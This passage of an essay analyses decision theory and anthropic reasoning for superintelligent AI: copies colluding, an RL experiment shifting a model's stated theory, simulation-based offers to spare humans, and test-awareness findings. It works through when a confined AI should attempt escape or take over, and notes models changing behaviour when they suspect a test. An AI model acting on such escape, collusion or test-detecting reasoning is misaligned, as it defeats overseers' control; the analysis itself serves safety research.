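However, the dilemma arises only if the copies want different things. An agent that cooperates loses one point and gives its copy two. If both want as many paperclips as possible and don't care who makes them, each should count the other's points as its own. Cooperating then adds one point to the total whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends cooperating too. The theories disagree if each copy cares about its own reward, task or survival. Overseers therefore can't rely on CDT to prevent collusion between copies that share a goal.

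### Training a model against its copies

Training might influence which decision theory an AI system follows, even if its developers never consider the question. A 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested this on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the dilemma with the payoffs above. In one, the model plays one of two stallholders who must each decide whether to hold or slash their prices, and it is told that the other is a copy of it reading the same instructions.

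For each version, the model produced 16 answers at a time. The experimenters scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it scores 24/15, or 1.6. The cooperators score below the group's average of 0.75, so the training makes cooperation less likely, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. In effect, the training compares what different choices would earn while the other answers stay fixed, much as CDT does.

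This training predictably taught the model to defect. It also changed the model's views on abstract questions, which interested the experimenters more. They asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to answer CDT. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts.

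The experimenters also used DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to the research institute Epoch AI, 407 of these test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, for example by working out what each theory recommends. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers to the attitude questions had changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had changed the other way. The net change was about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT before training.

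One objection is that the training rewarded the model for doing better than its copies, not for solving a twin prisoner's dilemma. The instructions promised points for cooperating, but a model cannot do better than its copies by cooperating. One commenter who generally prefers non-causal theories thought those theories would probably also recommend defecting here. If so, the model may have moved towards CDT only because people associate that theory with defection. This would weaken the experiment as evidence about how models reason, but the experiment would still show that training on a narrow task can change a model's stated philosophy.

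Nobody yet knows how large the effect would be in commercial training. The experimenters chose a very simple setting that made the effect easy to detect, and they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more realistic settings. But companies may do far more training of this general kind. Developers can also reverse the pressure by rewarding copies for their combined score, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. So two equally capable systems could end up with different decision theories because their developers scored teamwork differently.

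### What models say and what they do

Among released models, those with more skill on DTBench tend to reject CDT more. The correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude models, 0.55 for OpenAI's models, and about 0.8 for all models together. This might mean that better reasoning leads models to reject CDT. But for Anthropic's main models, rejecting CDT is just as closely correlated with release date, so anything else that changed steadily between models, such as the training text, could also explain the trend.

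Anthropic found some evidence that reasoning plays a part. When it let the same model think for longer, the model tended to answer more skill questions correctly and agree with EDT more often. A difference in training can't explain that result. A separate check on the most recent models was too noisy to be very informative, because longer thinking barely improved their skill scores.

The models may not favour EDT. Many mention functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding for every system that runs the same decision procedure. FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and most of the benchmark. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always followed that advice. In the other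 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed their shared recommendation in 10. The 12 are more informative because we can distinguish an agent that follows FDT from one that follows EDT only when the two theories disagree.

In one of those cases, an agent is blackmailed over a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though the payment does not prevent one. If scandals happen 10% of the time, an agent that always refuses loses $15 million on average. One that always pays loses $90 million more on average, because it receives the letter whenever there is no scandal. Claude Mythos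 5 refused, as FDT and CDT recommend. It recognised the problem from a published paper and noted the paper's answer, and Anthropic says that the model may have been influenced by knowing that this was a test.

All these results concern what models say about decision theory, and they don't establish what a model would do with something at stake. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the best theory, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Yet in another test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although FDT recommends taking one. It switched to one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. A model's stated choice in a particular problem can therefore conflict with the theory it says is best.

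A model's behaviour may differ from its stated opinions about decision theory. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may favour CDT, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. If so, a model's behaviour could move towards CDT while its opinions move away from it. In the Kimi experiment, opinions and behaviour moved together, which makes such a gap somewhat less likely. One of DTBench's developers thinks companies have not yet done much of the training that would favour CDT. To find out whether the gap exists, researchers would need to test models on decisions that affect the models' own results, as well as asking them what an agent should do.

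### Cooperating with agents that are out of reach

An EDT agent might also cooperate with agents it will never meet, which is called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains distant agents that reason much as this one does but have different goals. The agent and these distant agents cannot affect one another, but if it decides to give some weight to their goals, this is evidence that they have decided to give some weight to its goals. A CDT agent would see no benefit in this, since nothing it does can change how distant agents behave. For the same reason, the rewrite that led a CDT agent to take one box would not help here.

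Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calculates how much such agents could gain. In one version there are two kinds of agent, and each agent divides its resources between its own goal and the other kind's. The value of investing in a goal is the square root of the amount invested, so the first resources do the most good. Let *p* be the probability, from an agent's point of view, that any given distant agent is of the other kind. If both kinds are in the same position and choose the fairest efficient compromise, the results are as follows:

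| Probability *p* | Share each agent gives to the other goal | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gain is roughly proportional to the square of *p*, because when *p* is smaller, an agent is less likely to benefit from the other kind's help and the other kind also gives less. Treutlein lowers *p* to account for doubts about whether distant agents reason similarly enough to cooperate, so an agent with serious doubts would hardly change its behaviour. If returns diminish faster than in this example, the gain shrinks more slowly as *p* falls.

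An agent convinced by EDT might still not know what cooperation requires, because agents must also choose the same compromise without talking to one another. Treutlein shows that they can avoid waste only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, but there are many possible weights. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Treutlein thinks that agents might settle on it because a few plausible principles lead to it. Yet some groups could do better by leaving this compromise and cooperating only among themselves. The gains also depend on what the agents would do if they did not cooperate, which is unclear.

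For these reasons, evidential cooperation probably matters less for early decisions than the twin prisoner's dilemma does. A superintelligence could first secure its resources and decide later what share to devote to distant agents' goals. It would need to decide sooner if it was about to destroy something irreplaceable that those agents might value.

### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) argues that an altruistic agent should usually follow EDT even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. In the paper's example, one box holds a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The other holds ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

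On CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking one. On EDT, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box saves 9.9 expected lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. If the agent hedges by weighting these differences by its confidence in each theory, it should take one box when it gives EDT a probability above 1/9.8, or about 10%.

Now suppose that the universe contains 1,000 agents, including this one, that face the same problem and always make the same choice. On EDT, taking one box is evidence of saving 8,800 more lives. On CDT, the agent's choice still affects only one life. The switching point drops from about 10% to about 0.01%. An agent that gives EDT a probability of 5% would take both boxes if it were alone, but should take one box if it has these distant counterparts. The argument requires the agent to care about lives wherever they are, not only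 those near it.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with cases in which the choice matters under only one theory. Suppose the visible box is empty and the other contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Under CDT, the agent should be indifferent between taking one box and taking both, since the empty box adds nothing, while under EDT it should strongly prefer to take one. An agent that is 90% confident in CDT seems to have every reason to take one box, because it loses nothing if CDT is right. MacAskill and colleagues also think that an agent should be willing to pay $5 for a book that reveals the correct theory before it chooses between the boxes of medicine, even though this would be a waste of money under either theory alone.

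A critic could accept hedging in these cases but deny that we can compare the stakes across theories. On CDT, the agent cannot save the 8,800 lives, so the critic may deny that they should count for more than the one life it can save. MacAskill and colleagues recognise that they need a common scale, and propose one. Counting lives the same way on both theories is a natural choice, but it gives enormous influence to theories that the agent thinks are almost certainly false. With a million matching agents instead of a thousand, the agent would follow EDT even if it gave EDT a probability of only about one in nine million. If the universe is infinite, the comparison raises further problems.

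MacAskill and colleagues point out that the wager also works for FDT, which refuses to pay the blackmailer. An agent therefore can't escape the wager just by giving EDT no weight on the grounds that it recommends paying. It would have to reject every theory that takes account of distant agents' matching choices.

If the wager succeeds, the dispute between CDT and EDT matters less. Two altruistic superintelligences that gave EDT probabilities of 5% and 95% would both take one box and save the same people, but only if both accepted hedging. If each instead followed the theory it thought most likely, the first would take both boxes and the second would take one. An agent's view on whether to hedge is therefore also a philosophical prior that can change what it does.

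## Uncertainty about the agent's own situation: Sleeping Beauty and simulations

A superintelligence that runs as many copies may not know which copy it is, or whether the world it sees is real. If it can't find out by observation, it has to rely on an anthropic assumption. Philosophers often compare these assumptions using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she give to heads?

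*Halfers* say 1/2, because Beauty already knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. *Thirders* say 1/3. Elga argues for this by supposing that Beauty is told it is Monday. She should then put heads at 1/2, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. That makes Monday after heads and Monday after tails equally likely. Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails feel exactly the same to her, so they are equally likely too. Each of the three awakenings therefore has a probability of 1/3.

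*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) connects each of the two answers to a general rule. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, an agent reasons as if it were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, which leads to the halfer answer. Under the *self-indication assumption*, it reasons as if it were randomly selected from all the observers who might exist, which leads to the thirder answer.

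The dispute continues. David Lewis, a halfer, accepted that Beauty should raise her probability of heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's version of the halfer view with a case in which Beauty dreams. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 while dreaming, but lowers it below 1/2 when she wakes and learns that the researchers have woken her that day.

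### What a ticket is worth

Suppose that at each awakening someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants as much money as possible in total. The most she should pay depends on her decision theory as well as her anthropic assumption:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Under CDT, buying a ticket now has no effect on what Beauty does at any other awakening, so a ticket is worth her probability of tails. Under EDT, buying now is evidence that she buys at the other awakening, where she has the same information and reasons. At a price of *x*, she then loses *x* after heads and makes 2(1 − *x*) after tails. A halfer values this at ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, which is positive if *x* is below 2/3. A thirder values it at ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x*, which is positive if *x* is below 4/5.

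Two agents can therefore disagree about both probability and decision theory and still place the same bets. If Beauty pays up to 2/3, she could be either a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT. The other two combinations give different prices, because a thirder who follows EDT counts the extra awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes, while a halfer who follows CDT does not count it at all.

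In 100 experiments, Beauty would wake about 150 times and about 100 of her tickets would pay £1 each. She breaks even if each ticket costs 2/3 of a pound. At 75p each, she spends £112.50 to win £100.

The gaps between the odds these agents accept widen when tails leads to more awakenings. With 100 awakenings, the halfer who follows CDT still pays at most 50p, the halfer who follows EDT and the thirder who follows CDT pay at most 99p, and the thirder who follows EDT pays at most 99.99p. These prices correspond to odds on tails of 1 to 1, 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1.

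### Bets that guarantee a loss

The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed in 2010 that only the two combinations that settle on 2/3 are safe from a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty is a thirder who follows EDT. On Sunday, she accepts an even bet of 62.5p on heads, and she then pays 75p for a ticket whenever she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she wins 62.5p on the bet and loses 75p on the ticket. If it lands tails, she loses 62.5p on the bet and makes 25p on each of two tickets. Either way, she loses 12.5p. A halfer who follows CDT will sell tickets at 60p, and if she has also accepted an even bet of 70p on tails, she loses 10p whatever happens.

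On this argument, an agent should choose its anthropic assumption to suit its decision theory. But Briggs assumes that Beauty cannot distinguish her awakenings and makes the same bet at each. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presents a variant of the problem in which EDT agents can face a guaranteed loss whether they are halfers or thirders.

For example, suppose the researchers put Beauty in a red or a blue room at random and, if they wake her twice, use the other color the second time. She wakes in a red room. Under the halfer rule that Briggs studies, she updates on the fact that she sees a red room at some point. The probability of that was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so she now puts tails at 2/3, just as a thirder does. If she follows EDT and thinks she would make the same choice in a blue room, she will pay up to 80p, and so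 she will accept the same losing bets as the thirder.

Briggs objects to this halfer rule because an irrelevant detail can change its answer so much. Copies of an AI system would nearly always differ in such details, if only in the time on their clocks, so agents that follow the rule would mostly bet like thirders. Halfers who use the self-sampling assumption would not bet like thirders, because a randomly chosen awakening is as likely to be in a red room after heads as after tails.

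### Leaving the probability aside

Armstrong proposes to ask what Beauty should do without first settling what she should believe. His *anthropic decision theory* uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and looks for the policy she would want to follow at every awakening. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, she should pay only up to 1/2, because at a price of *x* the average is −*x* after heads and 1 − *x* after tails. A difference in what agents value can therefore affect their bets in the same way as a difference in their anthropic assumptions.

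Selfish agents are harder to classify. Suppose the researchers create one agent if a coin lands heads and two identical ones if it lands tails, and each agent cares only about itself. Armstrong finds that such an agent should pay up to 1/2 if it would count an identical agent created in its place as itself, and up to 2/3 otherwise.

The same approach applies to questions about the size of the universe. Suppose that two physical theories are equally likely, and that the universe contains one agent of a certain kind under the first and a trillion trillion under the second. A thirder would be almost certain of the second, even despite strong experimental evidence for the first. Under anthropic decision theory, an agent that wants the greatest total benefit also bets on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, because if it is right, all its counterparts win too. A selfish agent bets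 at even odds.

For agents that are not identical, Armstrong introduces *self-confirming linkings*. These are beliefs about how two agents' choices are related, and they become true if both agents hold them. An agent following his theory acts on such a belief when dealing with any agent that would do the same. Armstrong does not claim that this is the ideal decision theory. Agents that differ also need an agreed way to divide their gains, which he leaves open.

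None of this affects an agent that is sure that only one instance of it exists. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent's anthropic assumption may be barely noticeable in ordinary problems, and that the agent faces a Sleeping Beauty problem only if it believes there may be several instances of it. An AI system could easily come to believe this, since people already copy such systems and run them in artificial environments.

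### The chance of being in a simulation

Bostrom (2003) argued that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of minds like ours, nearly all such minds are in simulations. The argument uses a weak principle of indifference, under which an agent that cannot tell simulated minds from real ones should set its probability of being in a simulation to the share of minds like its own that are simulated.

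Agents may still disagree about whether anyone runs the simulations. Suppose an AI system gives a 5% probability to there being 999 simulated copies of it as well as the real one, and a 95% probability to there being only the real one. Under the self-sampling assumption, its own existence is no evidence for the simulations, so its probability of being in one is 5% × 999/1,000, or just under 5%. Under the self-indication assumption, the first hypothesis gets 1,000 times as much weight because it contains 1,000 versions of the system, including the real one, and the probability rises to 98%.

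The disagreement disappears if the agent is sure that the universe contains many civilisations and that 5% of them run 999 simulations each. In that case, 98% of the systems like it are in simulations, and both assumptions give a 98% probability that it is in one too. The choice of anthropic assumption therefore matters most when the agent is unsure whether the simulations exist.

### When restraint pays

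In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that an AI might behave well to please possible simulators, which he called "anthropic capture". The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* classes this as a way of controlling an AI's capabilities. Bostrom thought it would mostly affect young systems. A superintelligence that uses a small part of one planet takes far less computing power to simulate than one that has spread between galaxies, so an older civilisation could run a great many simulations of young systems.

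*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes using this idea to make AIs an offer. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its goals, it should later simulate many young AI systems that do not. Any system that takes over its simulated world but leaves the humans alone, and binds itself never to harm them, receives ten real planets. An AI that takes over the real Earth must then consider that it may be in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if its world is simulated.

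Let *s* be the agent's probability of being in such a simulation, *R* the reward for restraint there, and *C* the value lost through restraint in the real world. Restraint has an expected value of *sR* − (1 − *s*)*C*, which is positive when *s* is greater than *C*/(*R* + *C*). If *C* is 1 and *R* is 10, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent at 5% takes the planet and the agent at 98% spares it.

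That calculation follows CDT. Suppose instead that the agent at 5% follows EDT and wants its copies to have as many planets as possible in total. Its restraint is evidence that any copies show restraint too. If the simulations exist, the 999 simulated copies gain 9,990 planets and the real one gives up 1. If they don't, the agent only loses 1. The expected gain is nearly 500 planets, so it spares the humans. As with the tickets, the halfer who follows EDT makes the same choice as the thirder who follows CDT, and only the halfer who follows CDT takes the planet.

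### Before the attempt to gain power

Matolcsi's AI has already taken over, but Bostrom applied the same reasoning to a confined system that is deciding whether to escape. Suppose the system values its present position at 0.5, a successful escape at 0.9 and a failed one at 0. An attempt succeeds 80% of the time in the real world but never in a simulation, where someone is watching for it. If the system assigns probability *s* to being in a simulation, trying to escape is worth 0.72 × (1 − *s*), which is more than staying put only if *s* is below about 31%. A system that puts *s* at 5% values the attempt at 0.68 and makes it, while one that puts *s* at 98% values it at 0.01 and stays where it is.

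The difference would appear at the first serious opportunity to seek power, and it might not last. As an agent expands, simulating its surroundings convincingly takes more resources, so the agent should grow more confident that its world is real. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to bind itself before it becomes much more intelligent, and the offer lapses if the AI stops to test whether it is in a simulation. An agent that only postpones an escape can try again later, but accepting Matolcsi's offer is irreversible, and so is refusing it and killing everybody.

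### Whether the agent could tell

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), addresses the hope of keeping an AI unsure whether its world is real. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to detect this deception. For example, if it made a brilliant stock trade, a billion trades by human minds might follow within a day, and its developers could not fake those responses. AI systems already notice many tests. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach.

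This is a good objection to simulations that today's developers might build. It is weaker against simulations run by a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, which could also tamper with the AI's senses and even its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might worry a little about such simulators, but they doubt that the worry would do humans any good.

### What the simulators want

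Their main reason is that nobody knows what simulators would reward. Some might want an AI to spare humans, and others might be annoyed if it did. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the rewards are the same size, they cancel out, and even a small disadvantage in the real world determines what the AI does.

But the cancellation has to be nearly exact if the agent is confident that it is in a simulation. In Matolcsi's example, an agent that is 98% confident should spare the humans if the share of simulations that reward this exceeds the share that reward the opposite by just 0.2 percentage points. At 5% confidence, no imbalance would be large enough to justify sparing them. Matolcsi argues that there is an imbalance, because the descendants of humans have an unusually strong reason to simulate this period of history and would mostly be friendly to the people in it. He also hopes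 that AI systems will read his essay and treat it as evidence that some humans mean to keep the promise.

Matolcsi quotes another objection from Soares, that humanity's chance of ever building an AI that shares its goals may already be tiny. If success depended on 75 fifty-fifty events all going the right way, it would happen about once in 38 billion trillion attempts, and the few survivors would hardly have the resources to secure a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is that any civilisation roughly like ours succeeds, which is surely higher, and that the survivors could make up for a low chance by running more simulations.

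The second half of that answer depends on the anthropic assumption. Under self-indication, a thousand times as many simulations make up for a chance of success that is a thousand times lower. Under self-sampling, an agent that believes only one civilisation exists can never assign a higher probability to being in one of these simulations than to that civilisation having succeeded, no matter how many simulations success would produce.

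Bostrom's later paper *AI creation and the cosmic host* argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more very powerful beings whose preferences matter on the largest scales. Simulators are one form it might take. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that his case rests on a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Five assumptions that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 33% chance of all being true. That chance could still justify a minor precaution, but not one that requires the agent to give up most of what it wants.

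### What the agent gives up if the world is real

The switching point is 9% if restraint means giving up one planet. If the simulators expected the AI to give up a billion planets for a reward of ten, the switching point would be 99.999999%, and even the agent at 98% would refuse. Bostrom expected an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to behave much as if it were sure its world was real, because it could make so many more paperclips in a real world than in a simulated one.

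Sparing the Earth could also mean giving up a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the resources humans control would be very useful to an AI when it first begins to expand. The fastest way into space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, a far greater loss than ten planets.

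That is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, however, so Matolcsi thinks the simulators could offer several times as much. The switching point depends only on the ratio of the AI's loss to its reward, so it stays at 9% if the reward is still ten times the loss. The offer can therefore work even if the AI loses a lot by sparing one planet, but it could not persuade the AI to give up the whole universe, because the simulators would have nothing large enough to offer in return.

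### Goals that the agent can fully satisfy

An AI whose utility has an upper limit may be easier to influence. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants just 45 virtual paperclips. It can get all of them in a simulation, so it has no reason to care more about the possibility that its world is real.

Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that cares only about its own survival. In a simulation, it would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shares human goals, and would have at most a 25% chance if it harmed humans unnecessarily. Suppose that handing over power in the real world would lower its chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Since doing so in a simulation would raise that chance by at least 75 points, the AI should hand over power if it puts the chance of being in a simulation above about 6%.

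But an upper limit on utility also restricts what simulators can offer. Suppose that an agent's utility runs from 0 to 1 and that restraint would lower it by 0.5 in the real world. The reward cannot exceed 1, so the switching point cannot fall below a third, however many planets the simulators promise. An agent that values every planet equally has no such limit. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a simulation, an offer of a hundred times what it would lose in the real world is enough to make it show restraint.

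## Agents that keep acting on the beliefs they started with

Besides instrumental convergence, sceptics can appeal to how rational agents learn. An agent that follows Bayes' rule becomes more confident in the hypotheses that best predicted what it has seen. If two such agents keep seeing the same evidence, they usually end up with similar beliefs, even if they started with very different ones. If they also share a goal and a decision theory, they should make similar choices.

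### When shared evidence leads to agreement

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about two agents who watch the same endless stream of observations. If neither agent rules out anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain in advance that their probabilities for all future observations will converge.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, illustrates this kind of convergence with two agents that disagree about a coin. Before the first toss, one gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. Each gives its initial opinion as much weight as nine tosses, so after *n* tosses their probabilities for the next toss differ by 7/(*n* + 9). If 65 of the first 100 tosses land heads, one agent puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 61% and the other at 67%. After 600 tosses, the gap is about one percentage point.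 Their predictions about the distant future converge more slowly. In the lecture's simulation, the agents still differed by 23 percentage points after 600 tosses on some questions, such as whether heads would make up more than about 64% of tosses in the long run.

The condition about what each agent rules out is essential. If one agent is certain that the coin lands heads exactly half the time, and the other is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, no number of tosses will make them agree.

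Sceptics could extend the argument to rival superintelligences. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem to conclude that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about how play will continue, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. Two superintelligences that dealt with each other for long enough might likewise come to expect the same things.

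But the theorem guarantees only eventual agreement, which may come too late for an early action. Agents with credences of 61% and 67% still choose differently if the switching point is 65%. More coin tosses won't settle whether to follow CDT or EDT either. The theorem also concerns only what agents believe, and some agents do not act on their latest beliefs.

### Paying after the coin has landed

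An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its initial beliefs, even after learning more. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case where this matters. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails, so it seems to have nothing to gain by paying.

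An updateless agent pays anyway, because before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. If *h* is the agent's initial probability of heads, it should pay when 10,000*h* > 100(1 − *h*), or when *h* is above about 1%. With a fair coin, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.5% accurate.

Now suppose one updateless agent started with a 50% probability of heads and another with 0.5%. Neither ruled out either result, and once they have seen the coin they agree completely that it landed tails. The agent that started at 50% still pays, but the one that started at 0.5% refuses, because by its initial beliefs a policy of paying loses $49.50 on average. If the two agents updated on the evidence instead, seeing tails would make both refuse, whatever they had believed before the toss.

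Updateless agents do respond to evidence. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which Wei Dai first set out the theory, gives the example of an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores more for better predictions. Its best policy is to give the share of red balls among those left, so after one red ball it lowers its answer from 50% to 44%, just as an updating agent would. The two kinds of agent act differently when what an agent would do in one situation affects its results in another, as happens when someone is predicting its behavior.

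### Reasons to become updateless

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay after the coin has landed, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself, much as a CDT agent does before a predictor examines it. But if the coin landed before the agent knew about the deal, rewriting itself cannot help, because only an agent that was already updateless would have earned the $10,000.

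Paying looks even better in a symmetrical version of the case. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. An updateless agent always ends up with $9,900. An agent that updates and follows CDT refuses to pay, because it believes the payment cannot affect what the predictor does next, and so it always ends up with nothing.

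However, the benefits depend on which predictors the agent initially thought it might meet. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines another predictor, which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Nesov's. If the agent initially assigns probability *p* to meeting this predictor instead of Nesov's, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent that initially set *p* at 40% refuses to pay Nesov's predictor, even when it knows that is the one it has met.

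### What a limited reasoner has not worked out

These calculations take the agent's initial beliefs as given. A real agent has to decide which beliefs count as its initial ones, possibly before it has thought very much. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. The agent pays if it fixed its beliefs before calculating the digit, because those beliefs gave odd and even a probability of 50% each. It refuses if it had already calculated the digit when it fixed them.

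An ideal reasoner would not face this choice, because it would know all of mathematics from the start. Wei Dai assumed that the agent had some way of forming beliefs about mathematics it had not yet worked out, and left open how that should work. Besides digits of pi, a new AI system may not have worked out what game theory implies or how its rivals reason, and it may never have considered some possibilities. If it fixes its starting beliefs at that point, it will keep acting on guesses that a little more thought would have corrected.

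Some researchers therefore suggest a compromise, in which the agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. The three kinds of agent treat the two cases differently:

| The agent updates on | Coin landed tails | Digit turned out to be odd |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and calculations | Refuses | Refuses |
| Calculations only | Pays | Refuses |
| Neither | Pays | Pays |

The compromise lets an agent think as much as it likes without later regretting it. But agents with the same goal, skill and evidence could still fall into different rows of the table, so an agent's degree of updatelessness is also a philosophical prior.

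### Learning against strategic advantage

In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that no rule can give an agent the full benefits of both updating and not updating. A counterfactual mugging is very unlikely to happen, but Soto thinks bargaining between agents that can predict one another often has the same structure.

Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. Suppose a driver gets 1 for driving on while the other swerves, −1 for being the only one to swerve, 0 if both swerve, and −10 in a crash. An agent could wait to see what its rival does and drive on only if the rival swerves. It would never crash, but a rival that predicted this would drive on and win every time. If the agent would instead drive on whatever it learned, a rival that predicted this would do best to swerve. An agent that lets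 its action depend on its rival's therefore gives its rival some control over it, but one that doesn't may crash into a rival that has reasoned the same way.

An agent learns about a rival just by thinking about what the rival will do, so it might gain by fixing its policy before it has thought for long. That creates pressure to become updateless before a rival does. Soto argues that a rival could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned.

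Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that an updateless agent does learn, by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. In his view, it never has to fear information or stay ignorant, and it is the kind of agent that information can't harm.

Soto agreed with this description and admitted to caricaturing updateless agents as "scared" of learning. But the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which information, and it can base that decision only on its initial beliefs. An agent that expects timid rivals will choose to drive on regardless, while one that expects stubborn rivals will choose to respond to what it sees. If two agents each expect the other to be timid, they will crash. Soto had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would start with beliefs that avoid such crashes.

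Yudkowsky seems right about what updatelessness is, and his correction matters because an agent that refused to learn would be much easier to dismiss. But it does not answer Soto's point about coordination, because a policy that is best by an agent's initial beliefs can still lead to disaster if those beliefs are badly wrong about other agents.

Soto argues that even superintelligences may fail to avoid such disasters, because some tasks become harder as the agent becomes more capable. A stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to trick one another. Soto still thinks most deliberation is probably safe in practice, and that agents may notice this before they commit to anything foolish.

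It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over time. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who always make the bet with the highest expected winnings and tend to go broke sooner than cautious gamblers. But agents that always respond to their rivals might lose most of their resources to exploitation.

### Revising the starting point

A policy can also fail because the agent never thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) proposes a remedy. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new hypothesis, it works out what probability it should have assigned to that hypothesis at the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best under those revised initial beliefs.

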